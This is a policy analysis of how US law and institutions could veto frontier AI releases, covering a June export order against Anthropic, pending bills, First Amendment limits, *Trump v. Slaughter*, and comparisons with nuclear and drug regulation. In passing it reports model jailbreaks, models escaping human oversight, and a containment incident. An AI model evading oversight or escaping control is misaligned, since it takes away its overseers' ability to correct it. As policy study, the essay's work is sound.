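On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, as Lawfare explains. The government had learned that users could jailbreak Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Anthropic called the response "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could "halt all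 new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) interprets this as a retreat, because comparable models had remained available elsewhere. But the safeguards could equally suggest that the order worked, since the government got something it wanted in 18 days. It's hard to tell which reading is closer to the truth without knowing how much the safeguards improved on what Anthropic would have done anyway.

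The June order shows that the executive can stop a hosted model within hours, though perhaps not reliably. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented". Lawfare described the legal framework as at least plausible on its face. BIS has since removed its export classification for model weights, which may make a similar order harder to justify, although other export rules remain.

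The voluntary framework depends on a developer offering its model, and an export order has an obvious legal basis only when foreigners get access. An American developer whose staff are all US citizens could use a new model internally without exporting anything. A Chinese company can publish its weights without the US government's permission.

The White House has since added other commitments. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), President Trump's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is only "morally binding" and largely leaves companies to police themselves. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that in early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor may find a problem earlier, but hiring one doesn't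 give the auditor or the White House the right to block a release.

### The developers' own boards

A company's managers and directors can stop any release. They can also stop internal use, which none of the public authorities above can clearly do. OpenAI has the most explicit arrangement. Its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. OpenAI agreed to preserve the committee's power when the attorneys general of Delaware and California approved its restructuring in October 2025. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press that year whether the committee had ever used this power.

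Other developers have less direct arrangements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the directors but doesn't vote on releases. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, an internal governance body decides whether to release a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability.

These bodies see a model earlier than any outsider and can act without a lawsuit, but a delay costs their own company money while competitors carry on. Under its safety framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A board veto is therefore least dependable in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to release early.

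### The American proposals

Congress has been discussing a power to stop releases for several years. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework under which companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal). Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is narrower. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and forbid companies to deploy an advanced model unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, but it would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing.

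The pace of proposals increased after the June order and a summer of incidents with AI agents. The table compares the main ones.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy Department runs the tests | That the developer took part | Before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Orders of 45 and 90 days |
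| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Homeland Security Department | One of certain emergencies | During the emergency |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | The government, details unsettled | That the model is unsafe | Before release |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk above a set level of harm | After an evaluator's warning |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | The government | That training is too risky | Also a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
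| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Commerce Secretary | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Before release, with emergency orders available earlier |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | A new Commerce regulator | That the model qualifies for approval | Before release |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced it on July 23. It kept the core of the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that the House Democratic Commission on AI had opposed within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

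The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

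A developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington and the appeals court above it. Congress would receive a copy of each order but no vote on it. If the Secretary did nothing, the release would go ahead.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico obtained in October, would take the decision away from the executive. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department, not the developer, would then have to start the case by presenting its evidence to a judge of the same Washington court, who could suspend the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic’s draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

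The Senate negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, planned to combine a blocking power with a duty of care that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reports that they disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and that Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

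The newest bills go further. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would require models to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test the models, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other rules would take effect only after 18 months. At the present pace, companies could release several generations of models in that time.

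Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three.

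Several of these bills would give a veto over releases to an official appointed by a president who may oppose it. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. If a bill became law, an administration that disliked it could decline to use it. If officials did not act, a model would stay off the market under a licensing system but go on sale under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft.

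Deadlines can reverse that default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires a test by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, before each release. CAISI couldn't block the release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through without anyone deciding they were safe.

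### Developers and the wording of the test

Anthropic's draft would allow a suspension only if a model posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot mocked the thresholds for excluding a model that would kill 49 people and cause $999 million in damage. The more serious complaint is that a company has drafted the rule for when the government may stop its products. David Sacks made a similar charge about the November plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

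Anthropic's numbers match those already in California's law, and *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) uses the same figures for a wider range of weapons. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected policies the company had advocated since June. Companies know more than anyone else about how their models fail, so it would be foolish to ignore their drafts.

California's law uses the thresholds to determine which risks a developer must write about, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine which risks the government may act on. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not stop a release over a risk that falls below the threshold. A threshold that is sensible for paperwork may be much too high for a veto. The draft would also override some state laws, which Democrats have resisted.

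Amodei has moved towards stronger rules. In 2025 he urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and risk plans, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asks for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block risky training. The change doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic only wants weak rules.

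### Whether "imminent" comes too late

An imminence test works best for a danger that people can already see, such as an agent attacking a power company. It works poorly for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the work might take months and a judge could reasonably question whether the danger is imminent.

Suppose an evaluator concludes on a Monday that a new model gives this kind of help. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has until Thursday to tell the Commerce Department, whose lawyers then have to prepare a case. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but the reported terms don't require the developer to hold the release until then. An order the following week can still take down a model offered through a website, but if the developer published the weights on Tuesday, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

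The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one, and an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could argue that the risk begins when the developer publishes the weights, even if an attack is a year away. Whether a court would accept this argument is uncertain.

One good reason to want a demanding test is that officials could otherwise stop almost any release. The June order apparently rested on a jailbreak, and researchers have found ways to jailbreak most models. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better by using two standards. Its emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), while ordinary releases have to meet safety standards set in advance.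 Requiring immediate danger seems reasonable for an emergency order but not if that order is the only veto in the system.

### Use inside the company

A veto over release does not cover the weeks or months in which a company uses a model internally. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September asked for testing before both internal and external deployment, citing models that had escaped human oversight. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

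Several proposals cover internal use. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend it and would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from it. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use begins. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days also addresses the danger of automated research, because it would apply before a much stronger model starts helping to build its successor, whether or not the company ever sells it.

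The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). It would also let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The requirement matters because a legal order to stop a model has no effect if the company can't carry it out.

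Officials may not learn in time that a company has begun using a new model, because internal use, unlike a public release, isn't visible to outsiders. The FRONTIER Act is meant to solve this by giving independent evaluators access to records at any time, but only at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Officials would mostly have to rely on smaller developers to report their own dangerous models.

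### The free speech objection

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before anyone can hear or read it. American courts treat such orders with great suspicion, even when they would allow punishment afterwards. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model is speech, a veto over release could be a prior restraint.

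The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him 2 to 1. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. By then the Commerce Department ran the licensing system. The judges objected that it gave officials too much discretion, set no deadline once a case reached the president, and left applicants without review by a court. The department's licensing procedure still lacks that deadline and court review.

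*Bernstein* is weaker support than its fame suggests. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, so no final ruling followed. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but said that judges should consider its practical function when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

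Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. A programmer can read Snuffle and learn how it works, but even experts learn little from looking at a model's billions of weights. Supporters of the free speech argument can reply that developers publish weights so that other researchers can study them, and that a model's answers are made of words. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. No higher court seems to have settled the question for either weights or output.

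Even if a release is speech, the government can sometimes require permission first. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a cinema owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system and set out three safeguards for any such scheme:

- The censor has to go to court and prove that the speech is unprotected.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
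- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Anthropic's draft fits these safeguards well, since the Commerce Department has to persuade a judge before it can stop a release. The FRONTIER Act fits them less well. The Secretary has to justify an order at a hearing, but the developer has to ask for that hearing and then go to court itself. A provisional order could last 45 days, whereas the Supreme Court in *Freedman* pointed favourably to a New York procedure that required a judge to rule within two days of the hearing. A licensing system like the MONITOR Act is closest to Maryland's, because a model stays off the market unless the regulator approves it.

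The best answer to this objection is that a safety rule targets what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for large events in parks didn't need all the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials weren't judging what people would say. A test of whether a model can break into a bank's computers looks similar, but a test of whether it explains how to make a pathogen is harder to defend this way, because the danger lies in the information itself.

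Courts have occasionally blocked publication on national security grounds. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A court order blocking the release of an open-weight model could also become pointless if a foreign company released a comparable one.

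The free speech objection is probably strongest against a veto over publishing weights, weaker for a model that customers use through a website, and very weak for internal use, where the company isn't publishing anything. Unfortunately, the Constitution may therefore give the most protection to publishing weights, the one kind of release that nobody can undo.

### The Cato Institute's warning about executive power

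The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about officials abusing their control over AI companies than about companies escaping it. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI developers has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. Londono bases this argument on two disputes between Anthropic and the executive branch.

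The first case began with a contract in which Anthropic restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Cato Institute, the Defense Department threatened that, if Anthropic kept the restrictions, the department would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department (Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*).

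Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against the designation. The Cato Institute notes that Judge Rita Lin focused on free speech and due process and left out the underlying questions about surveillance and weapons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

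The second dispute, the June export order, came about three months later. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objected that the government had singled out one company's models. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, but it makes it a reasonable suspicion, particularly as a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, had publicly called Amodei "a liar". However, the government had evidence of a jailbreak, and it lifted the order once Anthropic added safeguards.

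Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (War on the Rocks) that even if the government's technical case was sound, valid evidence "demands a structured process", whatever anyone's motives were. This seems right, because outsiders can't tell a correct decision made in secret from one made out of spite. It's also a reason to pass a law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out that without a statute the government can act only through improvised uses of export controls and supply chain labels.

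Two of the proposals try to close those improvised routes. Anthropic's draft would bar every other department and official from suspending a model. The July FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that wording, an official could still send another letter like the one in June by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals. The executive may be reluctant to give up that option. In October, Michael said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

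## Can an independent body hold the decision?

One way to stop presidents from using export controls against companies they dislike is to give the decision to officials they can't fire. Congress could do this for most of the past century. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, Congress probably can't do it for any federal body with the power to block a release or an export.

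### What independence requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, is an example of the kind of independent agency Congress used to create. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC employs its own engineers, so it can check a company's calculations itself. It must also give reasons for its decisions, so a court can overturn a badly reasoned one.

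The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has less financial independence than the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The NRC charges applicants for most of its costs, but Congress still sets its budget each year. The Federal Reserve pays its expenses from its own income, so neither Congress nor the president can punish it by cutting its funds.

An AI commission would probably find expertise the hardest of these to secure, because most people who know how to test a frontier model either work for the developers or could earn much more by doing so.

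### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that President Wilson could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It made a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing any of the grounds the law allowed. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The justices ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, and did not use executive power. Dozens of agencies now have similar protections.

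*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) narrowed the exception. The president could dismiss the bureau's single director only for cause, and the Court struck down that protection. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, Congress could then protect only members of expert commissions without substantial executive power and junior officers with limited duties.

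In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". Slaughter sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It held that the FTC members' protection from removal is "contrary to the separation of powers enshrined in the Constitution" and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

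Chief Justice John Roberts argued that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly, and that they can't vote out a commissioner. He added that commissions insulated from the president tend to become more obedient to Congress rather than free of politics. Defenders of independent agencies cited their long history, but Roberts replied that the legislative veto had also been common when the Court struck it down in *Chadha*.

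Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling unsettled a practice dating to 1887, when Congress created the first modern independent agency. She also asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

### What the ruling leaves for an AI commission

The Court did not fully define executive power, but it named three FTC powers that count as executive: making binding rules, deciding in-house cases against companies, and suing on the government's behalf. More generally, an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. A commission that ordered Anthropic not to release a model, or refused Nvidia an export licence, would closely fit that description. The president could therefore very likely fire its members at will, although the Court ruled only on the FTC.

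The Federal Reserve is the one exception so far. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by 5 votes to 4, the Court upheld the Fed governors' protection against removal without cause. The majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of full presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for similar founding-era precedents for other agencies. Such a precedent would be hard to find for an AI commission. On exports, early precedent favors presidential control, since in 1794 Congress authorized President Washington to impose embargoes while it was in recess.

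*Slaughter* leaves two possibilities open. The Court noted that some powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature" and may help Congress legislate. A body that tested models and reported to Congress might keep its protection from removal, but that argument would fail if the body could also block releases. The Court also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. A specialised AI court might qualify, though the dissent doubted that the majority's reasoning could exempt such courts.

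Congress can still make a commission harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways, including requiring Senate confirmation, a quorum for decisions, and more than a simple majority vote.

Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and a developer needs four votes to release a powerful model. The president's party can't approve a release alone. If the president fires the two members from outside the party, no developer can get four votes and every release stops, so a president who favours releases has a reason to keep them. But if the law allows a release unless four members object, firing two members disables the veto. The voting rules therefore protect this commission only if a release requires its approval.

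Even then, the president could replace the two members with more agreeable people from the other party, if the Senate confirmed them. A future court might also reject the limit on party membership. A commission that needs four votes may also be slow or deadlock, even when a release is harmless.

*Slaughter* concerns only the federal government. California could still create an AI commission whose members its governor can't fire, unless Congress passed a law overriding state rules.

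### The nuclear commission and excessive caution

The usual argument against an independent licensing body is that it refuses approval too often. Officials who approve a dangerous reactor may lose their careers, but few people blame them when a safe one goes unbuilt. President Trump made this argument against the NRC in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorized 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Of those authorized since, only two have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for trying to prevent "the most remote risks" regardless of the cost, and for charging by the hour, which rewards slow reviews.

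Some reviews were slow. According to NRC records, Southern Nuclear applied for a licence for two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. Duke Energy waited nine years for its licence at the Lee site in South Carolina, and Dominion waited nine and a half for one at North Anna in Virginia. Dominion caused part of its delay by switching to another reactor design and later switching back.

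The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed at least 12 large reactors between 2012 and 2017, but companies finished only the two at Vogtle. Duke cancelled the Lee plant nine months after getting its licence. Companies withdrew several other applications, and the NRC lists six issued licences that later ended. This record supports the safety advocates quoted in *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), who blame cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy and Climate Change Mitigation* likewise finds that gas and renewable energy took most of the market for new generating capacity. A nine-year wait for a licence may still have killed some projects, since gas prices fell in the meantime. Even so, the number of reactors built is a poor measure of how cautious the regulator was.

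More recent reviews have been faster. The table, from the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, compares the planned and actual length of its safety reviews.

| Project | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1, test reactor | 21 months | 18 months |
| Kairos Hermes 2, test reactors | 14 months | 10 months |
| Abilene Christian University, research reactor | 22 months | 21 months |
| NuScale US460, reactor design | 24 months | 22 months |
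| TerraPower Kemmerer 1, power station | 27 months | 18 months |

The NRC set these schedules itself, so beating them proves little. Its environmental review for TerraPower is better evidence because it took 18 months, when such reviews had taken three to six years, according to Power Magazine. TerraPower still waited two years from its application in March 2024 to its construction permit in March 2026. Its reactor was the first commercial one the NRC had approved for construction in nearly a decade.

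The commission had begun to speed up before it lost its independence. It approved Hermes 1 while Joe Biden was president, and a 2024 law directed it not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) found that management changes, such as running reviews in parallel, had cut up to eight months from construction permit reviews. The commission didn't need new legal powers to make these changes. Congress and the commission's managers can therefore correct some excessive caution without giving the president control.

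### Capture by industry and by the White House

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. According to ProPublica, investigators found that close ties between Japan's nuclear industry and its regulator were a chief cause of the 2011 Fukushima accident. They said those ties allowed weak safety assessments that overlooked the possible effects of a major tsunami. Congress had the same danger in mind when it made the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission a separate regulator in 1975. It gave the job of promoting nuclear technology to the Energy Department, which it created soon afterwards.

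That separation has largely broken down since 2025. In June 2025, a year before *Slaughter*, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, the first NRC commissioner ever to be fired. The White House now reviews the commission's draft rules, and the president settles any disagreement. At a 2025 meeting, Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, told colleagues to assume that the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records ProPublica reviewed. Cohen also handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor startup, to staff at the agency responsible for regulating it.

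The White House had earlier shown drafts of its nuclear orders to company leaders, who could suggest edits. If a president controls the regulator, an industry only has to win over the president.

The agency has also lost much of its expertise. Between January 2025 and February 2026, 443 people left the NRC and 57 joined.

Supporters of the changes have a reasonable case on some rules, such as fence-height requirements that make little sense for a reactor buried underground. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide whether existing ones can keep running, and the NRC is meeting some of these deadlines. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, reported in August that it had renewed two operating licences in under 12 months, when such renewals had recently taken more than 18 (Nieh (2026), in *The Nuclear Opportunity has Arrived and it's Bigger than Texas*).

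Presidential control doesn't always make the agency faster, though. Camacho reports that the commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but the White House was still reviewing it the following February.

Some later reforms reduce outside checks. Public challenges to licences had often taken years, and in October 2026 the NRC set schedules so that most would end in about a year (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). In November it limited its independent expert committee to novel or safety-significant issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. It is too early to judge the effect on safety because companies have not finished building the commercial reactors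 the NRC approved under the new system.

### Drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never been legally independent. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can fire its commissioner. Every year it still blocks some drugs from sale, which suggests that a licensing body can work even if the president can fire its head, provided it has expert staff, a clear legal standard and a rule that products are barred until approved.

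The default mattered in the case of thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company was still waiting when doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962, Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug and to prove that their drugs worked.

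Reviews then became very slow. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines. The FDA now aims to review 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months and 90 percent of urgent ones within six. For drugs with new active ingredients, the clock starts after a 60-day initial check. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) found that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017. The time from the start of human trials to approval stayed at about eight years, because testing takes up most of it.

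Fast approval has had drawbacks. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Within the study period, 71 (32 percent) had a serious safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice. Only three were withdrawn, so most of these drugs remained useful despite the newly discovered risks. Problems were more common among drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had found a similar pattern in 2008, although the FDA disputed some of their data. Reviewers rushing to meet the deadline may have missed something, or difficult drugs may simply take longer to review.

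Slow approval causes deaths too. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews after 1992 saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000. These estimates are uncertain and leave out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but they are some of the best evidence that the FDA was too slow before 1992.

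The fees also revive the worry about capture. By 2018 they paid about 80 percent of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely officials had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. Defenders of the fees can answer that a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. The fees probably do more to speed up reviews than to make approval more likely.

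An AI licensing body could set deadlines and charge fees as the FDA does, but it would have to work faster, because a 10-month review would outlast the period in which many models are worth selling. The FDA can also rely on trials that measure a drug's effects in patients, whereas nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model will help a terrorist or escape its developer's control.

### Sweden's council of politicians

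Sweden tries to combine an expert decision with advice from parliament. Its law forbids arms exports without a permit, and since 1996 an agency, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, has decided most applications. The constitution bars ministers and parliament from telling an agency how to decide an individual case, a protection that *Slaughter* rules out in the United States.

Before deciding an important or difficult case, the head of the inspectorate consults the Export Control Council, made up of politicians from the parties in parliament. The members hear about the proposed export in confidence and give their views, but they can't block it. The head of the inspectorate chooses which cases to bring to them and can pass a case to the government if it raises a question of principle.

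The council resembles tiered review in the United States, except that smaller parties get a seat and no member can place a hold.

As with American holds, secrecy makes it hard to tell how much difference the council makes. The public record suggests that the inspectorate follows the government's foreign policy closely. It revoked permits for arms exports to Turkey in October 2019, after Turkey's offensive in Syria. It allowed exports again in September 2022, when Sweden needed Turkey's approval to join NATO, and cited the NATO application as a reason. That decision may have been right, but it appears to have been political.

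The council also did not prevent Sweden's best-known arms scandal. In March 2012 Swedish Radio reported that a government defence research agency had used a front company to secretly help plan a weapons factory in Saudi Arabia. The defence minister, Sten Tolgfors, resigned that month. The inspectorate and the council normally get involved when someone needs an export permit, and much of the planning took place before then.

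In 2018 Sweden made a buyer's record on democracy an explicit part of its test for arms export permits. Serious democratic failings now count as an obstacle to a permit but don't rule one out, and Saab has since delivered radar planes to the United Arab Emirates. Public rules like this let voters criticise a decision even when they can't see the advice behind it.

Congress could probably set up a purely advisory council of this kind for chip exports, but it couldn't give the members a veto. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could overrule decisions by the authority running Washington's airports.

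### Government institutes that test models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute already do some of the technical work that a licensing body would need. Both governments set up their institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025. The institutes test models under voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release, but neither can stop a model from being released.

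The institutes can still get problems fixed. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems*. The UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. But OpenAI wanted to fix these problems. It is harder to get a danger fixed when the fix would delay a profitable release, because the institutes can only advise.

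Neither institute is independent of its government. CAISI's director answers to the Commerce Secretary, and British ministers control the UK institute's budget and priorities.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

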